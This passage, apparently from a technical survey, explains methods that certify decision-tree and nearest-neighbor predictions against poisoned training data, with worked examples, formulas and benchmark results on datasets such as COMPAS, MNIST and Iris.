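| COMPAS (4,629) | Missing rows | 81.9 | 52.9 | 45.3 | 9.2 |
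| | Flipped labels | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Adult Income (32,561) | Missing rows | 86.9 | 72.8 | 60.9 | Out of memory |
| | Flipped labels | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | Out of memory |
| Ones and sevens (13,007) | Missing rows | 100 | 93 | 88 | 68 |
| | Flipped labels | 95 | 88 | 70 | 38 |

Flips are harder to certify than missing rows at the same budget, as the worked leaf would suggest. A flip amounts to deleting a row and adding it back with the other label. Allowing 0.1% missing rows together with 0.1% fake rows therefore covers every set of 0.1% flips and much else besides, and the certified share on COMPAS drops from 71.5% to 52.9%. (The paper's text prints 50.5% here, but in its table that number belongs to missing rows combined with flips.)

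COMPAS does worst of the three fairness datasets because no single question separates its two classes well. Meyer and colleagues compare the best first split's score per training example, which is 0.30 on Adult Income, 0.35 on Drug Consumption and 0.45 on COMPAS, where an even mix of two classes would score 0.5. When a leaf is close to evenly mixed, a few flipped labels can change its majority.

The certified share sometimes drops sharply as the budget grows. On Drug Consumption, the share certified under flips was 85.1% at a budget of 0.7%, or about nine labels, but only 7.1% at about thirteen. This happens because the tree has depth 1. Two test inputs that fall on the same side of every surviving split get exactly the same analysis, so Antidote-P certifies both or neither, and large groups of inputs lose their certificates at once.

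Deeper trees are harder to certify here too. With 0.1% of labels flipped, the certified share on COMPAS was 71.5% at depth 1, 51.5% at depth 2 and 34.0% at depth 3. On Drug Consumption, the shares were 94.5%, 83.8% and 8.5%. Meyer and colleagues explain that the analysis must assume the worst case at each node. If the first split halves the data, for example, all the wrong labels may be in one half, where they make up 0.2%. That part of the loss reflects a real risk, since an attacker could put them all there. But the analysis, like Antidote's, also lets the attacker use the full budget again at every level, which a real attacker could not do.

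The computation required varied just as much. Certifying one Adult Income prediction against label flips took 0.6 seconds at a budget of 0.1%, 810 seconds at 0.4%, and 5,200 seconds and 60 GB of memory at 0.6%. The other datasets typically needed less than a tenth of a second. Adult Income has 22,100 distinct feature values, against 219 for Drug Consumption and 53 for COMPAS, and each distinct value adds a split to check.

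### Differences between demographic groups

On COMPAS, with 0.4% of labels flipped, Antidote-P certified the predictions for 50.4% of White women, 38.8% of White men and no Black people. The same question gives the best split for every group, but it works better for White women, with a score of 0.41 per person compared with 0.46 for Black people (lower is better).

The results depend heavily on which label errors the user suspects. Meyer and colleagues first assumed that only Black people's records could contain wrong "reoffended" labels, as might happen if police arrest Black people more readily. At 0.4%, the certified share was about 50% in every group, but from 1.1% upward it was 32.9% for White people and zero for Black people. They then assumed instead that some White people wrongly had no recorded offense. The gaps nearly disappeared, and Black men became the group with the most certificates.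 Both assumptions describe unequal policing, and it's hard to see how to choose between them from the data alone.

The gaps were much smaller on Adult Income. Black men had a certification rate about 5% lower than other groups, and at higher budgets White women also had a somewhat lower rate than White men or Black women.

A low certification rate for a group could mean that its predictions are fragile or that the analysis is looser for it. For plain label flips on COMPAS, some separate evidence points to fragility. Meyer and colleagues repeatedly flipped 3% of the labels at random and retrained the tree. They found a set of flips that changed the prediction for 50% of the Black women in their sample, 37% of the Black men, 29% of the White women and 27% of the White men. The sample had only 100 people, so these percentages are rough. They say they cannot tell whether the data or the approximation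 causes the gap that opens at 1.1% under the first targeted assumption.

### Fragile or merely undecided

An input can lack a certificate for three reasons. Its prediction may be fragile, like those in the tied Iris leaf. The prediction may be robust but the analysis cannot prove it, as with the input 5 in the 13-point example. Or the computer may have run out of time or memory, as it did for all the gray digits at depth 3, in which case we learn nothing about whether the prediction is robust.

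Meyer and colleagues also looked for label flips that would change predictions on COMPAS, trying 10,000 random sets of flips at each budget for each of the 100 people. They found a changed prediction for 4 people at a budget of 0.5%, 15 at 1% and 32 at 3%. Antidote-P had certified 9.3% of the test inputs at 0.5%, which by their count leaves 86.7% undecided. At 3%, 68% were still undecided.

Most of that gap could be fragile predictions that random flipping is too weak to expose. Random flips change some labels in each direction and largely cancel out in any one leaf, whereas an attacker would flip them all the same way.

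Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, describe a much stronger search for damaging flips. The basic greedy approach tries flipping each label, retrains the tree each time, keeps the flip that hurts accuracy most, and repeats. With 5,000 rows and 500 flips, this could mean training 2.5 million trees. Timber saves work because one flip rarely changes the splits near the top of the tree. For each node, it computes in advance which flips could change the best split, then retrains only the part of the tree below the first split that might change.

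In tests on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, Timber flipped up to 10% of the training labels. The forest's F1 score (a measure of classification quality, at most 1) fell from 0.92 to 0.70 on Spambase, a collection of emails, and from 0.88 to 0.39 on Musk2, a chemistry dataset. If such an attack changes the prediction for a test input, that prediction is not robust to that number of flipped labels.

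This evidence doesn't yet show how many of the COMPAS inputs that Antidote-P fails to certify are actually vulnerable. Timber's budgets start at 1% of the labels, where Antidote-P certifies only 3% of COMPAS inputs, and Timber chooses flips to lower overall accuracy rather than to change one person's prediction. Calzavara and colleagues note that attacks on specific predictions have received little study for tree ensembles. The obvious next experiment would be to run such an attack on the uncertified inputs.

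### Forests and boosted trees

Practitioners rarely use a single shallow tree. A random forest trains each tree on a random selection of rows and features and takes a vote. Gradient boosting trains trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published method that proves poisoning robustness for either learner. Calzavara and colleagues cite only Antidote and Antidote-P for verifying trees against poisoning. For trees, the later paper *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) mentions only the 2020 work on abstract interpretation.

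One could try to certify a forest by running Antidote on every tree. The rows each tree may use would have to be fixed in advance, so that deleting one row doesn't change which trees use the others. If more than half of the trees have certificates for the same class, the vote cannot change. The obstacle is depth, because trees in the Timber experiments could be up to 25 levels deep, while Antidote already has trouble at three or four.

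Boosting is harder still, because a changed label in the first tree changes the errors that the second tree is trained to correct, and so on through the whole sequence. Calzavara and colleagues say this is why even their attack does not extend easily to boosted trees. A proof would have to track these effects for every possible training set at once.

Most existing work on groups of trees changes the learner. The most popular approach, as in Levine and Feizi's work, trains models on separate parts or random samples of the data and certifies their vote. The individual models can be trees. Calzavara and colleagues tested a related defense against the Timber attack, using hashing to pick each model's rows. It raised the F1 score under attack from 0.70 to 0.86 on Spambase, but only from 0.39 to 0.50 on Musk2.

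Vos, Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning*, instead add randomness to the training of a single tree to limit any one example's influence on the result. They bound the tree's expected accuracy under poisoning and the success rate of backdoor attacks, in which poisoned examples train the model to react to a hidden trigger. These bounds apply to averages over the random choices made in training, whereas an Antidote certificate covers one specific prediction by an unmodified learner.

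Papers on "verified" boosted trees usually address changes to test inputs rather than poisoned training data. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) check whether small changes to a test input can alter a trained ensemble's prediction. For a restricted class of ensembles, they can do this in polynomial time if the attacker may shift every feature by up to a fixed amount. The check doesn't cover changes to the training data, so a few poisoned rows could still have determined the prediction of an ensemble that passes.

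## Nearest neighbors with a fixed k: counting votes

Decision trees are hard to certify because one row can change a split, which reroutes every row below it. A nearest-neighbor learner has no splits. It stores the training set, and each stored example either votes on a new input x or doesn't.

The k-nearest-neighbor method (kNN) takes the k training examples closest to x and predicts their most common label. The radius-nearest-neighbor method (rNN) gives a vote to every example within a distance r of x, so the number of votes varies from one input to another. Both methods need a distance measure, which for the lender might combine differences in income, debts and years in the job. We assume for now that k, r and the distance measure stay the same whatever the attacker does, although in practice people often choose k by testing on the training data, which may be poisoned.

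### How far a replaced example can move the vote

Let a be the label with the most votes and b the runner-up, with s_a and s_b votes. Suppose the attacker replaces one training example with one of his own. In rNN, the worst he can do is remove a voter for a and add a voter for b. In kNN there are always k voters, and one replacement changes at most one of them. The new example may take the old one's place or push out the k-th neighbor. If the attacker replaces a neighbor with an example far from x, the next-closest example becomes a neighbor.

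Either way, the gap s_a − s_b shrinks by at most 2 per replacement, so after n replacements it is at least s_a − s_b − 2n. The prediction stays the same as long as this number is positive. If it is zero, the prediction stays the same only if the learner resolves the tie in favor of a. Jia and colleagues number the labels and let the higher number win ties, and they write I(a > b) for a term that is 1 if a has the higher number and 0 otherwise. The largest number of replacements they can certify is then

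n* = ⌈(s_a − s_b + I(a > b)) / 2⌉ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For the applicant whose nine neighbors voted seven to two, n* is 2 whichever label wins ties. The tie term matters only when the gap is even. If ten neighbors vote six to four, one replacement can make it five to five, so n* is 1 if a wins ties and 0 if b does.

Jia and colleagues prove only that n* replacements cannot change the prediction, but for a single input, n* + 1 can. The attacker replaces n* + 1 of the neighbors that voted for a with examples labelled b, placed exactly at x. This works unless so many training examples already coincide with x that some of the new ones don't get a vote. Apart from that case, the certificate is exact for an attacker who can replace examples freely. It is also exact for label flips, since flipping a neighbor's label from a to b changes the vote counts by the same amount as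 replacing that neighbor.

The proof relies on each replacement changing at most one voter, and ties in distance can make this false. Suppose 20 borrowers are equally far from the applicant and compete for the last five votes. If the learner draws five of them at random, adding one row can change all five voters. The ranking that Jia and colleagues fix in advance prevents this, as long as poisoned examples can't change the order of any two clean examples. Ranking by hash meets this condition, because adding one row doesn't change the hash of another. In their experiments, they ranked examples by their position in the dataset.

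### Deleting rows instead of replacing them

The lender was worried about inserted rows, so the possible clean tables are the training table with some rows deleted. The vote-gap formula is also sound for deletions, but it can greatly underestimate how many a prediction can withstand.

Suppose k = 3 and the training examples, from nearest to farthest, have the labels a, a, b, a, a, a, b. The vote is two to one, so the formula certifies 0 changes. That is correct for replacements, because changing the label of one of the first two examples to b reverses the vote. But if the lender deletes one of those two, the fourth example, also labeled a, becomes one of the three nearest, and the vote is still two to one.

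Working through the cases by hand gives a different budget for each kind of attacker, except that replacements and flips agree.

| What the attacker did | Change to check | Most changes that are always harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted examples | Delete examples | 3 |
| Removed examples | Add examples | 1 |
| Replaced examples | Replace examples | 0 |
| Flipped labels | Flip labels | 0 |

Adding one b at x only pushes out the b in third place, so the vote remains two to one. A second b pushes out an a and changes the prediction.

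Li and colleagues use a quick test for deletions as one step of a longer procedure. To check whether m deletions can change the prediction, the test takes the nearest k + m examples, deletes m of those labelled a, and counts the labels of the k that remain. With m = 3 in the example, the nearest six are five a's and one b. Deleting three a's leaves two a's and one b, so three deletions cannot change the prediction. With m = 4, the nearest seven are five a's and two b's. Deleting four a's leaves one a and two b's, so four deletions can change it.

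For a fixed k this test is exact. If it predicts a change, the change is real, because the k examples left over are the k nearest neighbors in an actual training set. In the other direction, suppose that some way of deleting at most m examples changes the prediction to another label, c. The k nearest survivors must all be among the original nearest k + m, so we can keep those k and delete the other m without altering the vote. If any of the m deleted examples is not an a, we can put it back and delete a surviving a instead. This takes a vote from a and takes none from c, so a still loses. Repeating the swap leads to the case that the test checks. (If the nearest k + m contain fewer than m a's, the attacker can remove them all, and the prediction certainly changes.)

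Let A be the number of examples labeled a among the nearest k + n, and B the number with the most common other label. The prediction a is robust to n deletions if A − n is greater than B, or equal to B when a wins ties. It is robust to n replacements if, among the nearest k examples, a leads the most common other label by more than 2n.

The difference can be large. Suppose there are two labels, k is 100, and 80% of the examples are labeled a however far out we look. The vote is 80 to 20, so the formula certifies 29 replacements. The deletion test certifies about 150 deletions, because four out of five examples that move up to fill the gaps also vote for a. If all the examples near the applicant have the same label, the prediction can withstand hundreds of deletions even when k is small.

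Li and colleagues also prove that if m deletions can change the prediction, so can any larger number. Binary search can therefore find the smallest number that changes the prediction, halving the range of candidates at each step. For a budget of 180 deletions, this takes 8 tests instead of 180.

### One budget against several inputs

So far, the attacker could use the whole budget against each applicant separately. But certified accuracy depends on how many predictions a single poisoned training set can make wrong. Counting the individually certified inputs often gives too low a bound because it allows a different attack on each input.

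Jia and colleagues improve the bound for rNN by grouping test inputs that have different predicted labels. To take away one of an input's winning votes, the attacker has to remove a training example with that input's predicted label. Each example has only one label, so each removal can take a winning vote from at most one input in the group. With a budget of n, the attacker can therefore remove at most n winning votes across the whole group.

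New examples are harder to divide up, because one example may lie near several inputs and add to the runner-up's votes for all of them. Jia and colleagues simply assume the worst, which is that all n new examples do so for every input. For an input that is classified correctly before the attack, the number of removals needed to change the prediction is then at least

c_i = max(s_a − s_b − n + I(a > b), 0),

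where a, b and the votes are those of input i. An input that is already misclassified costs the attacker nothing, so its c_i is 0.

The optimization problem is to find how many inputs the attacker can misclassify. Suppose the g inputs in the group are sorted from largest to smallest c_i, and w is the smallest position for which c_w + ... + c_g ≤ n. The attacker can misclassify at most g − w + 1 inputs, so the certified accuracy on the group is at least (w − 1)/g. The inputs must be sorted by c_i. Jia and colleagues sort by the vote gap, which can put two inputs with equal gaps in the wrong order when the tie rule favors only one of them, so the bound may be too high.

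Take two applicants, both classified correctly, and a budget of 3. Ties go to "repaid".

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted label | Repaid | Defaulted |
| Votes | 8 to 3 | 7 to 2 |
| Individually certified replacements | 2 | 2 |
| Votes if three new examples count against both | 8 to 6 | 7 to 5 |
| Removals still needed to change the prediction | 3 | 2 |

Three replacements can change either prediction, so certifying each one individually gives a certified accuracy of 0 for the pair. Changing both would take five removals, two more than the budget allows, so at least one prediction must remain correct. Certifying the two together therefore gives a certified accuracy of 1/2.

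At a budget of 4, the numbers of removals needed fall to 2 and 1, and the bound drops to 0. This is too pessimistic for two labels, because a new example can't count against both predictions. A new "defaulted" example, for instance, counts against the first applicant's prediction but supports the second's. Changing both predictions would take at least six replacements, because the two gaps have to shrink by 11 in total and each replacement reduces that total by at most 2. In general, joint certification can help an input only when the budget is between roughly half its vote gap and the whole gap. Below that range the input is already certified on its own, and above it the assumed new examples are enough to change the prediction without any removals.

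The argument fails for kNN because the number of voters is fixed. A new example that enters an input's neighborhood pushes out the k-th neighbor, whereas in rNN it pushes out nothing. If one new example enters the neighborhoods of two applicants, it might push out a "repaid" vote for one and a "defaulted" vote for the other, so both lose a winning vote even though the attacker removed no training examples.

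The grouping also affects the bound. A group can hold only one input per predicted label, so an input that doesn't benefit from grouping takes a place that another could use. Jia and colleagues first set aside the inputs that already have individual certificates and those that no group could help. They then build each group by taking, for each label, the remaining input with the largest vote gap. These groups gave better bounds than random ones.

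### Results on digits and photographs

Jia and colleagues tested both methods on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, which has small color photographs in ten classes. They described each image by histograms of oriented gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each part of the image. They measured distance by ℓ1, the sum of the absolute differences between features, and used k = 5,000 for kNN.

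Jia and colleagues compared nearest neighbors with two other defenses that rely on voting, adjusting the settings so that all the methods had similar accuracy without an attack. Bagging, which three of the same researchers had certified in earlier work, trains many models on random samples of the training data. For this comparison, it used 1,000 models, each trained on 20 digits, and its certificates hold with 99.9% confidence. Levine and Feizi's partition ensemble trained 2,500 models on separate parts of MNIST.

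With 1,000 poisoned MNIST examples (1.7% of the training set), the certified accuracy of rNN was 22.9 percentage points higher than that of bagging and 40.8 points higher than that of the partition ensemble. Jia and colleagues explain that one altered example changes one vote in nearest neighbors but can change several in the other methods. In a partition ensemble it can change two, because the old version may be in one part of the data and the new version in another. If each altered example changes two votes, even a unanimous vote of 2,500 models withstands only about 625 altered examples. The partition ensemble's certified accuracy at 1,000 would then be zero, so rNN's would be about 41%.

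Joint certification accounts for 15.1 of those points. Without it, rNN would lead bagging by only about 8 points. Neither competitor had a joint certificate at the time, but *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) later introduced one for bagging. At the smallest budget in its CIFAR10 results, the joint certificate raised the number of provably unchanged predictions from 7,432 to 7,727 out of 10,000.

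Jia and colleagues used the same certificates against backdoor attacks by adding a white square to one corner of the test images as a trigger. Certified accuracy was similar, because the trigger doesn't affect the predictions of a classifier trained on clean data.

Using such a large k lowers accuracy when there is no attack. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit and CIFAR10 has 5,000 of each class, so with k = 5,000 an image's neighbors can all share its label only if they include most or all of its class. Jia and colleagues found that a smaller k or r gives higher accuracy without an attack, but certified accuracy then drops faster as the budget grows. The formula makes this unavoidable because even a unanimous vote certifies only about k/2 replacements, so certifying 1,000 requires a k of at least 2,000. The deletion test, which applies when an attacker can only insert examples,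 has no such limit.

Better features raise certified accuracy because they put images of the same class closer together. Using features from CLIP, a feature extractor trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, raised kNN's certified accuracy on CIFAR10 by 43.0 points with 500 poisoned examples. But the certificate covers only changes to the CIFAR10 training set, so someone who poisoned CLIP's training data could still control the prediction. Jia and colleagues assume that CLIP is clean, although they avoided pretrained models in their main comparison because such a model might be poisoned.

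### Later comparisons with partition ensembles

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) point out in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that nearest neighbors beat the partition ensemble by a wide margin only when users accept low accuracy on clean data. They suspected that the advantage came from the learner and its features rather than from letting individual examples vote. To test this on CIFAR10, they built a partition ensemble in which each model was a radius-nearest-neighbor classifier with the same image features. A model abstained if it had no training example inside the radius. This ensemble's certified robustness was close to what Jia and colleagues had reported for kNN and rNN.

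Their explanation is a conjecture about how much poisoning any defense can tolerate. If the most efficient learner needs q clean examples to predict an input accurately, then no defense with N training examples can tolerate more than about N/q poisoned ones. They reason that once the attacker controls about one example in q, a sample large enough to learn from will usually contain a poisoned example. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for a few idealized problems, including one in which each class forms a round cloud of points, but not in general. If it is true, partition ensembles whose models learn from as few examples as possible are within a constant factor of the best possible defense. In line with this, training the models on more varied altered copies of the images roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples the ensemble could tolerate on CIFAR10 and more than tripled it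 on a set of traffic signs.

Changes to the voting scheme have helped much less. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains several times as many models and certifies up to 3 or 4 percentage points more of the test inputs. *Run-Off Election* (2023) reports further gains, in some cases with less computation.

Certified accuracy can be low even when no known attack reduces accuracy that far. On MNIST with 600 poisoned examples, Finite Aggregation with 1,200 partitions certifies nothing, according to *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023). The best attack known at the time poisoned three times as many examples and only reduced an ordinary neural network's accuracy from over 99% to around 90%.

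Part of this gap arises because an ensemble certificate treats each model as a black box that a single poisoned example can control. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) analyzes the models themselves, but only for label flips. On images of ones and sevens, a single kernel regression model, which predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples, still had a certified accuracy of almost 80% at a budget where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero. Nearest neighbors similarly benefit from a certificate that accounts for how the learner uses each example.

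### Counting the training sets on each side

A prediction is non-robust whether one unlikely training set changes it or half of the possible training sets do. Counting the training sets that change it distinguishes these cases. *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (Karlaš, Li et al., 2020) studies tables with missing or doubtful entries. Each row has a known label and a short list of possible feature values, one of which is correct. Choosing one value for every row gives a possible training set, so N rows with M options each give M^N such sets. Karlaš and colleagues ask whether all of these lead to the same prediction and, if not, how many lead to each label.

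In the simplest case, k = 1, we can count the training sets in which each of the N × M candidate values is the nearest neighbor, without going through the training sets one by one. A candidate is the nearest neighbor when every other row takes a value farther from x than the candidate is. The rows' values are independent, so the count is the product of the number of farther values in each of the other rows.

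One of their examples has three rows with two options each, which gives eight possible training sets. In the lender's terms, rows 1 and 2 are borrowers who repaid, and row 3 is a borrower who defaulted. The options are sorted from farthest to nearest.

| Option | Farther options in the other two rows | Training sets in which it is nearest | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, first value | 0 and 0 | 0 | Repaid |
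| Row 2, first value | 1 and 0 | 0 | Repaid |
| Row 2, second value | 1 and 0 | 0 | Repaid |
| Row 3, first value | 1 and 2 | 2 | Defaulted |
| Row 1, second value | 2 and 1 | 2 | Repaid |
| Row 3, second value | 2 and 2 | 4 | Defaulted |

The prediction is "defaulted" for six training sets and "repaid" for two. Sorting makes the count fast because only one row's number of farther options changes between consecutive lines, so the product is easy to update. The total work is proportional to NM log(NM), and most of it is sorting.

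For larger k, the scan treats each option in turn as the k-th nearest neighbor. Exactly k − 1 other rows must then take closer values, and the number of these rows with each label decides the vote. Karlaš and colleagues count the combinations by adding one row at a time and recording the number of ways to reach each vote count. With k and the number of labels fixed, the time still grows only slightly faster than NM.

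A shorter method works when there are two labels and the question is only whether all the training sets agree. To check whether any of them predicts "repaid", it gives every row labelled "repaid" its closest value and every other row its farthest. If this training set still predicts "defaulted", they all do. The deletion test also checks only the most favorable case.

Sorting also makes it possible to count the deletions that change a prediction. Suppose the lender's 1,000 sorted rows begin with a a b a a a b and k = 3. Of the roughly 41 billion ways to delete four rows, exactly five change the prediction, each by deleting four of the five nearest a's. The prediction is therefore not robust at a budget of 4. The fraction of deletions that change it is tiny, but an attacker could have known exactly where to put his four rows. The fraction is more informative about accidental errors. Karlaš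 and colleagues use the counts to decide which doubtful row a person should check next, and they stop once the predictions for a set of validation examples no longer depend on the doubtful rows that remain.

Counting is easy here because the rows are independent. In *Certifiable Robustness for Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, Fan and Koutris (2022) consider tables that break consistency rules, such as a rule that two rows with the same customer number must show the same income. A possible training set is then a consistent subset of the table to which no deleted row could return without breaking a rule.

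The difficulty of checking robustness depends on which columns the rules use as conditions. If the rules can be ordered so that each one's condition columns include all of the previous one's, as with one rule about customer number and another about customer number and year, the check takes polynomial time. If a single key such as the customer number identifies each row, it takes linear time. But if two rules have conditions that don't nest, such as one about customer number and another about address, the problem is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Fan and Koutris prove this even for k = 1, where the learner uses only the closest row.

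## Nearest neighbors when k is tuned on the poisoned data

The nearest-neighbor certificates so far assume that the lender fixed k before looking at the data. People usually try several values of k on the training set and keep the one that predicts best, so any poisoned rows in it can affect which k they choose.

The standard way to choose is p-fold cross-validation:

1. Divide the training set at random into p groups of about equal size.
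2. For each candidate k, predict the labels in each group using only the rows in the other groups, and record the fraction of wrong predictions.
3. Average this fraction over the groups and keep the k with the lowest average.

With 1,000 rows and ten groups, testing each candidate k takes 1,000 predictions, each requiring a search through about 900 rows. Li and colleagues estimate that tuning can take 30 minutes on the 60,000 MNIST digits, while a single prediction takes less than a minute.

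The learner L now includes the tuning step, so different training sets in Δn(T) may lead to different values of k.

### How a distant row can change a prediction

Li and colleagues distinguish two ways poisoning can work. In direct influence, poisoned examples change which neighbors vote on the input. In indirect influence, poisoned examples elsewhere change k, the number of neighbors that vote.

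Suppose the lender chooses between k = 1 and k = 5. To keep the counting simple, each row is its own group, so cross-validation tests it against all the other rows. On the clean table, k = 1 misclassifies 20 rows and k = 5 misclassifies 21, so the lender uses k = 1. The applicant's nearest neighbor repaid and the next four defaulted, so the prediction with k = 1 is "repaid".

An attacker now adds one invented borrower labeled "repaid" in the middle of a tight cluster of defaulters, far from the applicant. The invented borrower becomes the nearest neighbor of two of those defaulters, so k = 1 misclassifies them. With k = 5, the real defaulters around them still outvote the invented borrower.

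| | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the clean table | 20 | 21 |
| New errors on nearby defaulters | 2 | 0 |
| Error on the invented borrower | 1 | 1 |
| Total errors | 23 | 22 |
| Prediction for the applicant | Repaid | Defaulted |

The lender switches to k = 5 and turns the applicant down by a vote of four to one. The vote-gap formula certifies that one changed row cannot overturn that vote. But deleting the invented row brings k back to 1 and the prediction back to "repaid".

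For this reason, Li and colleagues call Jia and colleagues' approach unsound. The criticism is fair only if someone applies the vote-gap formula to the whole procedure, including tuning. Jia and colleagues derive their guarantee from the majority vote itself, and their theorem is correct for a fixed k, which it takes as given. Elsewhere in their paper, Li and colleagues say more mildly that the earlier method needs someone to supply k. A lender relying on the formula can choose k in advance or tune it on a separate table that no attacker could have altered.

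### Keeping every k that might win

Li, Wang and Wang (2022) presented the first method to cover the tuning of k in *Proving Robustness of KNN Against Adversarial Data Poisoning*. The slides for their talk, *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks* (2022), lay out the steps. The method computes a range for each candidate k that must contain its cross-validation error for every way of deleting up to n examples.

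To get this range, it checks each held-out example, meaning each example in the group whose labels are being predicted. The attacker's best way to make a correct prediction wrong is to delete neighbors with the correct label, and the best way to make a wrong prediction correct is to delete neighbors with other labels. Either way, after m deletions the k voters all come from the nearest k + m examples, as in the deletion test for a fixed k. The examples that could be wrong after some deletions give an upper bound on the error, and those that stay wrong whatever is deleted give a lower bound.

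Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, use the same scheme for wrong labels. In their example, the error rates of four candidate values of k lie in [0.1, 0.2], [0.1, 0.3], [0.3, 0.4] and [0.3, 0.5]. The method discards the last two candidates because their error is always at least 0.3, while the first candidate's is at most 0.2. Antidote uses the same rule to decide which splits of a decision tree to keep.

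The 2022 method then checks the new input with every remaining value of k. The prediction is robust if all of these values give the same label and n deletions cannot change that label for any of them. This is sound because tuning on any training set in Δn(T), including the real one, selects a value of k that the method kept.

The method is incomplete, partly because its error ranges are too wide. It gives the attacker the full budget again for each held-out example. With a budget of 10, the upper bound may include 10 harmful deletions around each of 1,000 borrowers, although 10 deletions in total can be close to only a few of them. The final check also ignores which deletions would cause a particular k to be chosen. It may combine a k that is chosen only after deletions in one part of the data with a full budget of deletions around the new input.

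On small datasets, the loss in accuracy was modest. Li and colleagues report that on Iris, with a budget of 2, plain enumeration took 4,770 seconds. Their method took 1 second and gave the correct answer for 93.3% of the test flowers. On Digits, a set of 1,617 small images of handwritten numerals, enumeration took 8,032 seconds even with a budget of 1. Their method again took 1 second, with 96.1% accuracy.

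### A quick check over all candidates

When the 2022 method fails to prove robustness, it returns "unknown". In *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, Li and colleagues added a search for training sets that change the prediction, so their second method can also disprove robustness. It first tries a quick proof and searches only if that fails.

The quick check works with label counts instead of individual examples. Suppose nine neighbors split seven to two between "repaid" and "defaulted". There are 129 ways to delete one, two or three of them, but only eight combinations of labels among the deleted neighbors, such as "two repaid, one defaulted". The vote depends only on the combination, and the check only has to consider the most damaging one, in which every deleted neighbor has the winning label.

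For each candidate k, the check finds the label y that the k nearest neighbors predict and applies the fixed-k deletion test, in which y must still win among the nearest k + n examples after losing n votes. The check also requires y to be the same for every candidate k. A prediction that passes is robust whichever k cross-validation would choose, so the check doesn't need to run cross-validation.

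One line of the printed algorithm takes y from the nearest k + n examples, but the text and the worked examples take it from the nearest k. Li and colleagues must mean the nearest k, since kNN predicts from those. The slip doesn't affect the result, as long as ties always go the same way. Suppose the nearest k predict a but the nearest k + n predict b. If y is a, the check fails because deleting n examples labeled a leaves b ahead. If y is b, the check also fails. At most n of the examples labeled b lie beyond the k-th neighbor, so deleting n of them leaves no more than there are among the nearest k, where a already wins.

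### Narrowing the search

If the quick check fails, the method runs cross-validation once on the full training set to get the normal prediction y. It then looks for a removal set, a group of at most n examples whose deletion changes that prediction. For each candidate k, it computes how many examples near the input would have to be deleted to change y if that k were chosen.

As with a fixed k, binary search finds this minimum, because any removal that changes the prediction can be extended to a larger one that also changes it. Suppose deleting i of the nearest k + i examples changes the prediction. For any j > i, deleting those i examples and the next j − i examples farther out leaves the same k voters, so the prediction changes in the same way.

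Any successful removal set for this k must include at least the minimum number of examples from the nearest k + n. In the lender's table of 1,000 rows, the nearest seven have labels a a b a a a b, from nearest to farthest, and the minimum for k = 3 is four. With a budget of 4, all the deletions must come from those seven rows, which leaves 35 removal sets to try instead of about 41 billion. With a budget of 5, one deletion can come from anywhere in the table, which leaves about 70,000 sets to try instead of more than 8 trillion.

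The search has to allow distant deletions because they may cause cross-validation to choose this k. If some candidate k already predicts a different label with nothing deleted, the minimum is zero. A removal set then only has to change k, and the search is no narrower than plain enumeration. Li and colleagues report that this never happened in their experiments. If so, changing k alone could not have changed any of the predictions they tested, and every successful removal set included some of the input's neighbors. We therefore can't tell from their experiments how often purely indirect influence occurs in practice.

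For each removal set, the method has to find out which k cross-validation would now choose. Starting over every time would be far too slow, so it stores the examples that each candidate k got wrong on the full training set and updates these lists. It removes the deleted examples from the lists, then retests an example only if both of these conditions hold:

- At least one deleted example was among its neighbors, counting as many neighbors as the largest candidate k uses.
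- The quick check cannot prove that its prediction stays the same.

All other examples keep their old result. If the newly chosen k gives a different prediction for the input, the method returns "falsified" and the removal set, so anyone can verify the answer by retraining.

### Groups that stay the same

When the method deletes examples, it leaves every other example in its original cross-validation group, but ordinary software may not. If the software shuffles the rows and then splits them into ten groups, deleting one row can change the whole shuffle. Even without shuffling, deleting a row near the top of the table moves some later rows into different groups.

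So the search analyzes a learner that assigns each row to a group independently of the other rows. A lender could build one by using a hash of each row to choose its group.

Predictions that pass the quick check don't depend on this assumption, because their proof covers every candidate k and never uses the groups. Falsified predictions may depend on it, since a removal set that works only because it changes k may stop working when the software divides the remaining rows differently.

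Other learners have settings that people tune in the same way, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. Li and colleagues suggest that their analysis of cross-validation would also apply to these settings, though they tested it only on kNN.

### How many predictions the search settled

Li and colleagues tested six datasets with 10-fold cross-validation. They limited plain enumeration to 7,200 seconds per test input and the other methods to 1,800. To imitate poisoning, they inserted a random number (up to n) of altered copies of existing examples.

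On the small datasets, enumeration provides the true answers. For Iris with a budget of 2, enumeration certified 14 of the 15 test flowers and falsified one, taking 3,086 seconds per flower on average. The new method gave the same answers in 5 seconds. The results table lists 13 flowers certified by the 2022 method, but the accompanying text gives 11. With a budget of 3, enumeration left 14 flowers undecided, and the new method left one. On Digits with a budget of 1, enumeration settled only one of 180 images, while the new method settled all of them in about 3 seconds each.

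The next table gives the results for larger budgets, as percentages of the test inputs. The last two columns show only the inputs certified by the earlier methods, which cannot falsify robustness.

| Dataset (training examples) | Budget | Certified | Falsified | Unknown | Certified by the 2022 method | Certified by the vote-gap formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (135) | 3 | 86.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 73.3 | 0 |
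| Digits (1,617) | 16 | 80.0 | 19.0 | 1.0 | 80.6 | 0 |
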